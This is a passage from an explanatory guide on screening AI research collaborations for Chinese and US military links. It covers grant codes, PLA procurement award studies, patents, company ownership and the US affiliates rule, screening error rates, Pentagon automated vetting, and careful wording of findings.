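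Pentagon funding is easy to trace too, because grant numbers begin with a code for the office that awarded them, such as FA9550 for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, N00014 for the Office of Naval Research and HDTRA1 for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. A screener can search acknowledgements for these codes and find the papers even if the authors have misspelled the office's name. China's defence projects are much harder to follow. Stoff and colleagues found staff profiles that give project names only as "XX" or "XXXX", which they take as a sign of classified or military work.

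The Pentagon also publishes its calls for research proposals, which show what it wants from academics before anyone has written a paper. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman examined calls from 2007 to 2023, especially those for AI researchers. They argue that calls for "basic" research still enlist academics in a war-fighting agenda, and that the word "basic" lets them avoid moral questions about it. The House committee takes a similar view of the funding, treating every Pentagon-funded project as potentially useful to an army, but it objects to sharing the results with China, while Widder and his co-authors question the research itself.

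A call for proposals shows what the funder intends, but researchers are good at describing their existing work in a funder's language. To connect a call to a paper, a screener has to follow the grant number from the paper to the award, read the award description, and then find the call under which the award was made. Even then, the link shows that the military paid for the research and why, but not whether it ever used the research.

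Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed the sponsors of 36 meetings of the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024. After removing duplicates, universities, publishers and other organisations that do not work on the technology, they had 469 companies and research institutes from around the world. They searched each sponsor's website and the wider web, and compared the names with six databases of arms makers and surveillance companies. By their count, 44 per cent had ties to military or surveillance applications.

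That percentage combines two kinds of work, and a company that sells cameras to the police counts as much as one that builds missiles. It also describes companies, not research. A sponsor pays for a stand, meets students it might hire and has no say over most of the papers, so presenting at the conference does not in itself link a computer scientist to the military. The study is good evidence of who has an interest in the field, and Garcia and Katirai mainly use it for that.

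For a screener, Garcia and Katirai's most useful result is that about 30 per cent of the sponsors with such ties did not publicly disclose them. They had to find the evidence elsewhere, so an office that relied on companies' own websites would have missed these ties.

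## Contracts, patents and company records

Companies often leave military customers off their websites, but those customers publish some of the missing information. The PLA announces many of its purchases online. An announcement that a university has won a contract is the best public evidence for the fourth claim on the ladder, that the institution sold AI work to the military. Patents and company registers add to this evidence, mostly by showing who owns an invention or a supplier.

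### How the award study worked

McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, which they believe is the largest set of Chinese military AI purchases in any public study. The notices list the project's title, the winner and up to three bidders, and about three-quarters also list a price.

1. They searched military procurement notices for Chinese keywords, from "neural network" and "swarm" to "algorithm" and "Internet of Things".
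2. They sorted the results by title with two more lists. Words such as "drone" or "target recognition" counted towards AI, and words such as "hospital" or "canteen" counted against it.
3. They asked a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, whether each purchase met their definition of AI.
4. They accepted the answer if the title words and the model agreed. If the two disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

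This means people review the doubtful cases, but nobody routinely reads a notice that the keywords and the model have both misjudged. Such errors could be fairly common, because the title list also includes "data", "server" and "software". The definition is also broad, covering hardware that may enable AI as well as data collection and processing, so an ordinary data server could pass both tests. McFaul and colleagues checked some of the model's work by hand and describe that work as accurate, but they do not publish an error rate.

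The term "AI-related" doesn't always mean what a computer scientist would expect. Chengdu JOUAV, a drone maker with clients in 40 countries, won 12 of the contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment.

The number of winners depends on how the researchers treated subsidiaries. An appendix gives 1,747 winning organisations and the main text 1,560, probably because the main text counts a subsidiary's awards under its parent. This merging reduced the number of organisations with at least two awards from 439 to 338. It stops a large group from looking like many small suppliers, but hides which part of the group did the work.

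McFaul and colleagues classified only those 338 winners. The other 1,200 or so had one contract each, and the figures that follow leave out any universities among them. A university missing from the study may therefore still have sold to the PLA.

### Universities among the winners

Of the 338 organisations, 55 were research institutions. They won 423 contracts.

| Winner | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates | 92 |
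| Seven Sons of National Defence | 114 |
| Other universities and research institutions | 217 |

The study gives 224 for the last group, but its other figures imply 217 (423 minus 92 and 114). Either way, just over half of the contracts went to institutions that a search limited to the academy and the Seven Sons would have missed.

The 423 contracts also leave out those won by research institutes that belong to state-owned arms companies, because the study counts these institutes with their owners. The institutes won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, about three times the recorded value of what the universities and the academy won. The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, for example, has an academic-sounding name but belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned defence company. Anyone counting "AI research institutions" that supply the PLA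 has to decide whether to include these institutes.

Several of the winning universities are well known abroad. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts, including one for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. Tsinghua won seven, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated "low" risk, won five, one of them for software that helps unmanned vehicles recognise their surroundings as they navigate. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in ASPI's tracker at the time, won three, including one for a hardware prototype for navigation in swarms.

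The research office can use the awards to test the watchlists. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, ASPI rated 29 "high" or "very high" and 14 "medium" or "low", and it had no profile for the other eight. An office that flagged only the top two ratings would have caught 57 per cent of these universities (its recall). ASPI did not design its ratings to predict sales, and it has expanded the tracker since, but the result is a good reason not to treat a low rating as clearance.

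The Pentagon's Section 1286 list looks uneven too. It includes the whole of Shanghai Jiao Tong, which the contracts make easier to understand, since the university has sold AI work to the military as well as running defence laboratories in other fields. But it includes Tsinghua only through a centre for international strategy. The academy's Institute of Automation won five contracts but is not among the ten academy bodies on the list. One of those contracts was for algorithms that detect magnetic anomalies, which navies use to look for submarines.

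The study credits each award to the university as a whole, so none of this identifies a laboratory. To link an award to a particular partner, the office needs either the original notice, which may name a school or a contact person, or a staff member's page that lists the project.

### What one award proves

An award notice is good evidence that a military buyer chose the named supplier for the job. The office should check who issued the notice, because in a minority of cases the buyer is a state-owned arms company instead of the PLA. It should also check the type of notice, because some in the study announce a purchase from a single supplier without competition, and a buyer may publish such a notice before anyone has signed a contract.

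A contract award does not prove that anything was delivered or used, and it is not evidence about the supplier's published research. For example, a university might sell the air force a simulator for training drone pilots, and its computer vision group might have published a method for finding vehicles in drone footage. Both involve drones, but the air force may never have heard of the paper.

Much of this work appears to be small in scale. Contracts with research institutions averaged $161,438, compared with $747,340 for state-owned companies. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, a news report on a companion study, describes short development times that allow quick and fairly cheap testing. A contract of this size may pay for an experiment that the PLA later abandons.

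Those averages exclude contracts without a published price, which make up 36 per cent of awards to research institutions. The recorded total is $43.4 million. If the unpriced contracts cost the same on average as the others, the true total would be about $68 million. The unpriced contracts may well have cost more, since a buyer could have withheld the price because the project was sensitive.

Contract titles can be just as uninformative. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". The Chinese word 某, "a certain", often appears in place of the equipment's name, and the Chinese title of Tsinghua's virtual-target contract contains "XX".

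The earlier request for proposals may fill the gap, because it describes what the buyer wants. In the companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of these requests from the same two years. Among much else, the PLA asked for decision-support systems, algorithms that combine data from several sources, and tools that improve sensors. A request does not show who won the work, so the office has to match it to an award by buyer, title and date.

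Losing bids are also informative. The notices list 3,789 bidders, more than twice the number of winners. A university that bid for a swarm-control project and lost has not sold anything to the PLA, but it was willing to. Its bid is a reason to ask the partner about its defence work, but is not evidence for the fourth claim.

McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024. This is a rise of 20 per cent, not 16 per cent as they report. They conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchases, which is plausible, but the count would also have risen if the PLA had only published a larger share of its notices.

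### Patents and the papers they cite

A patent application names the inventors and the applicants, who normally own the patent if the office grants it. A joint application from a university and a military institute is usually better evidence of collaboration than a joint paper, because the two sides have to agree on who owns the result and share the legal rights to it, while a colleague can be named on a paper as a courtesy.

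Some military applicants are easy to find. US Navy patents usually belong to "the United States of America as represented by the Secretary of the Navy". When federal funding pays for an invention at an American university, the university must acknowledge it in the patent, so a Navy grant can be traced in patents as well as in papers. For Chinese applicants, the office has to match names in Chinese characters, as it does for affiliations.

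The search will still miss some inventions because governments keep certain military patents secret and patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing. A search in December 2026, for example, will find few applications filed after the middle of 2025.

A patent's subject is evidence of what a laboratory works on. The Institute of Automation holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms, according to McFaul and colleagues. These patents support the claim that somebody there does research with military uses, but they don't show that an air force has bought or tried the algorithms.

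Patents also cite scientific papers, so researchers can follow research towards its applications on a large scale. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) did this for computer vision and surveillance, collecting more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of indicators.

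Of the 1990s papers cited by any patent, 50 per cent were cited by a surveillance patent, compared with 79 per cent for the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the two decades. Much of that rise comes from growth in the number of papers cited by any patent, which went from 664 to 2,327, a 3.5-fold increase.

Kalluri and colleagues also read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents. About 90 per cent involved extracting data about people, and 68 per cent involved human bodies or parts of them, such as faces. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025, and Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site, reports figures of 90 per cent for the papers and 86 per cent for the patents. The manual reading is the more convincing half of the study because people judged what each document was about.

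Kalluri and colleagues write that surveillance patents "used" the research, but they measured citations, which are weaker evidence of use. Inventors may cite papers only as background or to explain how their invention differs, and patent examiners add citations of their own. The word list can also misclassify patents, because patent lawyers like to mention every conceivable application. For example, a patent on sharpening blurred photographs may refer once to security cameras.

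Suppose 100 patents cite a laboratory's papers, and an automatic search finds a surveillance word in 70 of them. A reader then finds that 25 of the 70 mention surveillance only in a long list of possible uses, 30 cite the laboratory's work as background, and 15 build on its method. The automatic count is 70, but a critic of the laboratory could defend only the 15 that build on its method.

A screener could adapt the design to military links by searching the citing patents for military applicants instead of military words. An arms maker's name on the application is much stronger evidence of a military link than a passing mention of "defence". But the 30 background citations would remain, so somebody would still have to read the patents.

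### Tracing a model into military research

Military researchers' own papers occasionally contain evidence that bears on the fifth claim, that the military uses a particular result. The best-known case is ChatBIT, which Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described adapting an early Llama model, one of the language models Meta lets anyone download. They trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather and process intelligence and inform operational decisions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and others were from Minzu University and Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons.

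PLA researchers used Llama, a foreign model, to develop a military tool. The evidence is unusually direct because the researchers named the model themselves, so nobody had to infer the link from a citation or a shared author.

The ChatBIT paper does not show that soldiers or commanders use the tool, and it does not specify whether the tool had entered service. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. Its developers reported that it beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they defined performance.

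Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that the ChatBIT project had achieved much, because other models train on trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. Her objection is weak because developers need that much text to build a model from scratch, and ChatBIT's developers started from one that Meta had already trained. 100,000 dialogues can be plenty for adapting a finished model.

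The case is also not evidence of a relationship between Meta and the PLA. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised, but it had little power to enforce the terms on a public model. A search for joint papers, grants or contracts would have missed this link because the PLA researchers only needed to download the model. Similarly, if a university refuses a joint paper but publishes the same method and code openly, a military can still use them.

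Anyone citing the case should start from the ChatBIT paper itself, because one version of the Reuters story is inconsistent. It identifies the model as Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama, which came out five months earlier, and it counts three institutions but names four. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker and arms company, used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Again, there is no evidence that any aircraft carries the result.

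Military use is easier to establish for hardware than for research, because other countries can watch a drone in the air but cannot see which research papers went into its software. According to McFaul and colleagues, Sichuan Tengden, a company with no declared state owner, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

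### Who owns the supplier

Most of the PLA's AI suppliers are companies, and a company's name may not show who is behind it. Registration records help because they can show when a company started, who its shareholders are and how much capital they have committed. If a professor founded a company, or a university holds shares in it, the company may connect a laboratory to a military contract that does not appear in the laboratory's publications.

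McFaul and colleagues combined such records with what companies publish about themselves. They classed 243 of the 338 suppliers as "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. They add that many of these almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the label does not establish that a company is independent.

iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor, shows the difficulty. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech-recognition company on the US Entity List, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. But the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives. On paper, the listed company had left, although its managers had not.

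Until 2025, the export restrictions of the US Entity List applied to a listed organisation and its branches, but not to legally distinct subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them too. BIS feared that listed companies could avoid the restrictions by setting up new companies. In September 2025 it issued a rule extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations (Federal Register, 2025). The rule also covers companies owned by organisations on the Military End-User List and by certain sanctioned parties.

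BIS designed the threshold to match the one the US Treasury uses for sanctions. It counts indirect ownership and combines the shares of several listed owners. The invented cases below show how it would work.

| Owner of the company | Does the 50 per cent rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A listed company owns 49 per cent | No, but the exporter must investigate further |
| Two listed companies own 30 and 20 per cent | Yes, because the shares add up to 50 |
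| A listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of this one | Yes, on the Treasury's method, although the listed company's economic share is only 25 per cent |
| Executives of a listed company, who are not listed themselves, own all of it | No, but the exporter must investigate the ties |
| A military institute that is on no list owns all of it | No, but the company may itself be a military end user |

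The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* points out the gap behind the last case. The rule applies based on ownership by listed organisations, and many military bodies are not listed. The fourth case resembles iFlytek Digital, the PLA's busiest nontraditional AI supplier, so a rule written to stop evasion through subsidiaries might not automatically cover that company.

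The restrictions also pass only from an owner to the company it owns. BIS listed Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics in September 2025, but this would not restrict Fudan University even if the university held most of the shares. To judge how far Fudan is responsible for the company's sales to the PLA, the office would need more evidence than the shared name. It would need to know whether the university held shares when the sales took place, and whether it chose any of the directors.

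The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. For now, under the old test, the Entity List's restrictions apply to a legally separate subsidiary only if BIS has listed it by name.

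If the suspension ends, exporters will have to find out who owns their customers, and BIS will be able to hold them liable for a mistake even if they did not know about a listed owner. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner, but not how large the owner's stake is, will have to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception. For a university, this would matter mainly when it sends controlled equipment or software to a partner's company, and much less when it publishes a paper.

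### When Chinese sources close

BIS warns of "limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions". Foreigners' access to such data in China has worsened. In 2023, CNKI cut off many foreign subscribers, and some overseas users lost access to Wind, a large commercial database of Chinese financial and company information. A search may therefore find no military shareholder only because the searcher could not open the right record.

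Gaps can also create false trends. McFaul and colleagues are missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they compared only the later months of 2023 and 2024. Those months account for 2,288 of their 2,857 notices, leaving 569 for the first four months of both years combined. Comparing the two full years would show a jump in purchases that came partly from the missing files.

McFaul and colleagues cite many Chinese company and institute pages through Perma.cc, a service that stores a copy of a web page at a permanent address, so those pages should remain readable if the originals disappear. A copy held by an outside service is more useful than a screenshot, because the institution under scrutiny can't reasonably suspect the office of editing it. For a contract, the office should save the award notice and the request for proposals, with the buyer's name, the date and the winner's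 name in Chinese characters.

Web archives often cannot copy pages behind a login or database search results, so the office has to download company records itself and note the date. It can also ask the partner for an extract, since someone in China can probably still open the register. A refusal does not prove that the company has a military owner, because a scientist may have good reasons not to send company records abroad.

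An archived page also preserves any errors in the original. If a buyer cancels an award and removes the notice, the archived copy still shows a sale. An office that can find a notice only in an archive should look for a later cancellation or correction before relying on it.

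## From evidence to a finding: how reliable it is

By this stage, the research office has a folder on its proposed partner, with saved web pages, a list of papers and perhaps an award notice. Someone has to turn this evidence into a finding that a dean or a funding agency will act on. How reliable that finding is depends first on which of the five claims it makes.

| Claim | Best public source | Main false positive | Main false negative | How far to trust it |
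|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The institution does defence research | An official page on its supervisor or security credentials | An outdated page, or another institution with a similar name | An institution whose official pages have disappeared | Far, but only for the institution as a whole |
| 2. This laboratory or author does defence research | For a laboratory, its designation or full Chinese title; for an author, a dated affiliation | Two people with one name, or a job the author has left | A laboratory without the designation, or an author who names only the university | Far for a designated laboratory; little for a person matched by name alone |
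| 3. The two sides worked together on this research | The paper itself, with its statement of who did what | A courtesy author, or one author with two addresses | Work that nobody published | Far that they share a paper; moderately that they worked together |
| 4. The institution sold AI work to the military | The award notice | A purchase that isn't AI, or one that the buyer cancelled | A classified or unannounced contract | Far that the buyer chose this supplier; little on what it delivered |
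| 5. The military uses this result | A military document that names the method | A citation that somebody reads as use | Almost every real case | Little; even for ChatBIT, the evidence stops at military researchers |

The last column is a judgement. Nobody appears to have published a measured error rate for any of the five claims, for China or any other country. Nobody outside the military could measure one for the fifth claim, because outsiders don't know how many research results the military uses.

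Small errors at each step also add up. Suppose an office identifies the right institution 95 per cent of the time, the right author 90 per cent of the time, and a designation that is still current 90 per cent of the time. If these errors are unrelated, all three steps are right in 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 of cases, or 77 per cent, and the finding is wrong nearly one time in four.

### Why most flags can be wrong

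Even a good screen can produce mostly wrong flags if real links are rare. In an invented example, 300 of 10,000 AI papers have a real link to a defence laboratory, a base rate of 3 per cent. A screen catches 240 of the 300, a recall of 80 per cent, and wrongly flags 485 of the other 9,700, or 5 per cent. Of its 725 flags, 240 are right, a precision of about 33 per cent, so an office that treated the flags as findings would be wrong about two times out of three.

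The same screen gives very different results on other collections of papers. These figures are invented too.

| Collection | Real links per 10,000 papers | Flags | Flags that are right | Unflagged papers with a real link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A field with few defence ties | 100 | 575 | 14% | 0.2% |
| The example above | 300 | 725 | 33% | 0.6% |
| Papers from a heavily military university | 3,000 | 2,750 | 87% | 8.3% |

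A flag is much more reliable in the third collection than in the first, but a clean result is less reliable, because about one in twelve of the papers that pass has a real link. An office should therefore record which papers it screened as well as the results.

Real base rates are hard to find. The nearest public figure comes from *short-term researcher ties may fall outside U.S. disclosure rules*, an October 2026 press release from Digital Science, which runs the Dimensions database. The company compared the affiliations on more than 3 million federally supported papers with the restricted lists of the United States and its allies. It found that 2 per cent of researchers had both an American affiliation and one at a restricted organisation in the same year. This figure comes from a screen, so it includes that screen's mistakes. Governments also restrict organisations for many reasons besides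 defence work. Digital Science sells screening data.

In the same analysis, 48.2 per cent of researchers with both kinds of affiliation held the American one for two years or less. Screens tend to miss these researchers because their recorded affiliation in the United States was usually the host university, and disclosure forms may not capture the earlier tie.

### A second check

Suppose the office in the first example adds a second check, such as looking for an official page that gives the laboratory's full Chinese title. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the correct flags pass, since many laboratories have no such page online, and 1 per cent of the wrong ones do. That leaves 96 of the 240 correct flags and about five of the 485 wrong ones. About 95 per cent of the surviving flags are right, but the office has confirmed only 96 of the 300 real links, so its recall has dropped from 80 per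 cent to 32 per cent.

About 624 flags fail, and 144 of these (23 per cent) are real links that have no confirming page. The office should therefore file failed flags as unresolved, not as cleared, and come back to them if the decision is important enough.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Before any screening, the odds that a paper has a real link are 300 to 9,700, or about 1 to 32. The screen flags 80 per cent of papers with a real link and 5 per cent of those without, so a flag multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16, to about 1 to 2. The second check passes 40 per cent of the real links and 1 per cent of the false ones, so passing it multiplies the odds by 40, to about 20 to 1, or 95 per cent.

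Multiplying like this works only if the second check is independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose a watchlist gives a university the wrong alternative name, as the Section 1286 list does for one in Xi'an, and this error causes 49 of the 485 wrong flags. The second source is a commercial database whose makers copied the watchlist, so it confirms all 49. It also passes about four of the other 436 wrong flags. With 96 correct flags and 53 wrong ones surviving, precision is 64 per cent, although the office still believes it is 95.

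In the worst case, the second source adds no information to the first and passes 40 per cent of the flags whether they are right or wrong. Precision then stays at 33 per cent, and the office discards 60 per cent of the real links it had flagged.

### Sources that share their mistakes

Reports on Chinese defence laboratories share sources much as the watchlists do. Stoff and colleagues cite the House Select Committee's reports to explain why their study was needed, and their co-author John Sava is the committee's senior investigator, though a disclaimer in the study states that it does not represent the committee's views. The study covers 45 laboratories and recommends that the government add them all to the relevant lists. The committee has since made a similar request to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon agrees, a screener in 2027 may find the same laboratory in the study, the committee's letter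 and the official list, and count three sources even though the same few people may have supplied the evidence for all of them.

The committee has also influenced how the government checks such claims. The House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (2026) lists recommendations that the Pentagon adopted, including automated vetting. The Pentagon also promised to assess the damage in selected cases from the committee's reports. These assessments will provide a useful independent check if Pentagon staff go back to the original papers and grant files, but could repeat errors like the two that Defense News found if staff start from the committee's summaries.

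Shared data has the same effect as shared authors. The committee's report, the study by Stoff and colleagues and Digital Science's analysis all rely on Dimensions, so a wrong affiliation there could appear in all three.

These overlaps don't make the claims false. A university page that calls a laboratory a national defence laboratory is good evidence, whoever found it first. But the office should trace each claim to the earliest document behind it and count documents instead of reports. It can also consider whether the makers of a second source would have noticed an error in the first. Somebody who has read the laboratory's own Chinese papers probably would have, but a vendor that imports government lists every night would not.

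### How to measure the errors

To measure an error rate, researchers need a ground truth, which is a set of cases where they already know the answer. They can collect one in several ways, all of them biased.

The simplest way to test a screen is to use affiliations that authors declare. Papers from NUDT or the US Naval Research Laboratory have the military link printed on the first page. A tester can hide that line, run the screen on the co-authors, funders and subject, and count how many of the papers it finds. But openly military institutions are the easiest to detect, so a screen that does well on NUDT may do badly on a laboratory that leaves "national defence" out of its English name.

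Authors who give a laboratory's defence title only in Chinese, as many at NUDT's information systems laboratory do, could supply harder test cases. Researchers could apply a method to these authors' English papers and check the results against their Chinese papers.

Court records and leaked documents can reveal hidden links. A jury found the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber guilty after he lied to Pentagon investigators about taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme, according to Defense News. The case established an undisclosed tie, but not that any army used his research. Prosecutors also choose their cases, so a ground-truth dataset built from court files would mostly contain the kinds of links they were already looking for. Leaks are also selective, and someone first has to authenticate them.

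The best method is probably for experts to recode a sample by hand. Two readers of Chinese would examine the same papers separately, without seeing the screen's results, and a third would settle their disagreements. The sample has to include papers that the screen did not flag, because any false negatives will be among them.

That part takes a lot of reading. In the first invented example, 60 real links remain among 9,275 unflagged papers, about one in 155, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain about two. The readers can find more by concentrating on papers where missed links are likely, such as those from universities that SASTIND helps to run. If 50 of the 60 missed links are among 1,000 such papers, reading 200 of them should turn up about ten. The readers would then weight each group's results by the group's size to estimate the total.

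Agreement between the readers can also look better than it is. If each marked 3 per cent of the papers as linked, choosing them at random, they would agree on about 94 per cent of all papers, because both would nearly always answer "no". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Readers who each mark 3 per cent of the papers as linked and agree on 95 per cent of all papers score (0.95 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

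No published study seems to have done all this for military links, but researchers have checked single steps. Dalsgaard and colleagues compared recorded funders with the printed acknowledgements. In the study of names in pinyin, two native speakers of Chinese judged 80 pairs of papers. McFaul and colleagues checked some of their language model's work on contracts but give no error rate. Stoff and colleagues cite a source for each designation, so anyone can recheck the 45 laboratories, but readers can't tell from the study how many others it missed.

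### Automated vetting at the Pentagon

The Pentagon plans to screen on a far larger scale than any university, but its inspector general reported a severe staff shortage in May 2025. According to Defense News, two people oversaw more than 27,000 awards. To check them all in a year, each would have had to review about 54 every working day.

About 80 per cent of the Air Force transactions in the inspector general's sample also lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had not done a required annual check on whether researchers had joined banned recruitment programmes. Defense News obtained these findings through an open records request. The official web page for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) omits the report's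 text because the report contains classified information.

The January 2026 memorandum called for automated vetting tools and also covered continuous monitoring and a common database of research grants. The Department of War's public announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*, promises automated vetting tools only "where practicable". Other agencies are also turning to automated vetting. Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reports that the Transportation Department uses AI to look for applicants' links to potential adversaries.

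The Pentagon told Defense News that it does not disclose the criteria or weighting of its threat assessments, whether people or software carry them out. But some of the criteria are public. The Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) instructs staff to examine foreign recruitment programmes, funding, patents, and ties to organisations on any of 13 government lists. It prohibits proposals to do the research with a listed organisation, though a senior official can grant a waiver in the case of a university. Staff must take steps to reduce the risk if an applicant was affiliated with a listed organisation in the past five years or had a co-author from one, but they cannot refuse funding for co-authorship alone.

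Staff compare these past ties with the lists as they stand at the time of the review. So an American who published with a Fudan computer scientist shortly before the Pentagon listed the university would need such risk-reducing steps in an application that autumn. Requiring them may be a sensible way to manage future risk, but it is not evidence of past wrongdoing. Some of the 13 lists also have little to do with armed forces, such as one that concerns the forced labour of Uyghurs. A match therefore doesn't justify the words "military-linked" until somebody has checked which list it came from.

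The weight of each factor remains secret, and so does the method the software will use to match names and identify authors, two steps where many errors arise.

David Cattler, who led the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency until September 2025, argues for automation because there are too many researchers, and too many alerts that repeat one another, for people to manage alone. Software can find patterns and direct analysts to the important cases, and the analysts then judge context and intent.

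The invented error rates from earlier support his view of the workload. If 3 per cent of 27,000 awards had a real link, the screen would flag about 1,960 awards, which two people could review at about four a day each. But the screen would miss 162 of the 810 real links, and about 1,310 of the flags would be wrong, so the reviewers would need enough time and knowledge to overturn two flags out of three.

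Jeffrey Stoff doubts that the Pentagon has enough of that knowledge. He spent 18 years as a government analyst and Chinese linguist, and resigned in 2021, frustrated with research security. He would let AI do simple, laborious jobs, such as comparing the organisations on disclosure forms with the names on blacklists, and have people inspect the results. He says some ties are not machine-readable, and the department needs more staff who understand the language, the culture and the research rules. Even the simple comparison needs inspection, because a program that looks for identical text can miss Huazhong's defence laboratory over an ampersand. Both men want people to make the final judgement, but Cattler trusts the software more.

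The universities' objection goes further, because the people who check the software may share its assumptions. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities fears that software will repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative, a programme of the first Trump administration that prosecuted scientists over ties to China, sometimes on inaccurate charges. A reviewer who thinks that any joint paper proves a close relationship will confirm a flag based on one, and the human check would then fail for the same reason as a copied watchlist.

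Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which also fears ethnic profiling, complains that the Pentagon has neither explained what data the tools will collect nor asked for the community's views. The department has a reason to keep its weightings secret, since people could work around a published formula. But it could publish error rates, such as how many flags its reviewers overturned and how many real links the software missed, without helping anyone evade the software.

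It may soon have the data to do so. The American Institute of Physics's news digest *The Week of Jan 12* reports that the January memorandum requires yearly spot checks of every award with risk-reducing measures and at least 25 per cent of the others. If staff chose that second group at random and checked it without knowing the software's result, they could measure false negatives on thousands of awards. Few universities could do that. Mistakes also have immediate consequences. *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026) reports that audits of 30 universities in 2026 led to more than 80 termination-related actions, some of them against organisations that were not on the Section 1286 list.

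### Writing the finding

The written finding should claim no more than the evidence supports. The examples below are invented.

| Evidence in the folder | Fair wording | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| SASTIND has an agreement with the university | "China's defence science agency jointly supports the university." | "The university works for the military." |
| The laboratory's website gives its defence title | "China designated the laboratory for defence research, according to its website in 2025." | "The laboratory's professors build weapons." |
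| One joint paper | "The two groups published a paper together in 2024." | "The American group helps the Chinese military." |
| An award notice | "An air force unit chose the university to supply decision-support software." | "The university runs the air force's AI." |
| A citation in a military journal | "Authors at a military academy cited the method." | "The military uses the method." |

Much of the confusion comes from "linked to" and "tied to", which fit all five rows and lead many readers to assume the worst one. To use a more specific verb, such as "supervises", "employs", "paid" or "cited", the writer has to decide which relationship the evidence supports.

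A finding should include the date of each piece of evidence and the date of the search. Even recent documents can be hard to date. The Department of War's matrix dates the January memorandum 7 January 2026, AIP dates it 8 January, and the House committee refers to a memo of 9 December. The Pentagon had 45 days to begin its damage assessments, so the deadline fell in January or February, depending on the memo's date. The office should also set a date to review the finding, because laboratories change their names and people change jobs.

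The folder should contain a saved copy of every page that the finding relies on, with the original Chinese beside any translation. Another person should be able to trace any sentence in the finding to the document that supports it.

The finding should also state what the office searched for and did not find. For example, it could say, "We searched for the laboratory's three Chinese names in the PLA's public award notices for 2023 to 2026 and found no contract." A reader can repeat that search, whereas nobody can support a claim of "no military links". The finding should also list what the search could not cover, such as classified contracts or a database that the office could not open. If the base rate of military links is high, as at a university with many defence laboratories, the finding should state that a search with no results is only weak evidence that the laboratory has no such links.

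Before anyone acts on the finding, the people it describes should have a chance to reply. The office can send them the draft and its sources, ask about specific points and give them a couple of weeks to answer. A laboratory may show that it lost its designation, or an author may show that someone else with the same name wrote the air force paper. The finding should include any reply, even one the office does not accept. Some scientists cannot safely discuss defence work with a foreign university, so silence should not count as evidence against them. For the same reason, the office should ask whether a published affiliation is correct, and not ask for project details.

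Individuals need more protection than institutions do. A finding about a laboratory can name only the laboratory. It should name a scientist only if the evidence concerns that scientist's own work and the reader needs the name to make the decision. It should then give the name in Chinese characters and the relevant institution, so that readers don't mistake one Wei Zhang for another.

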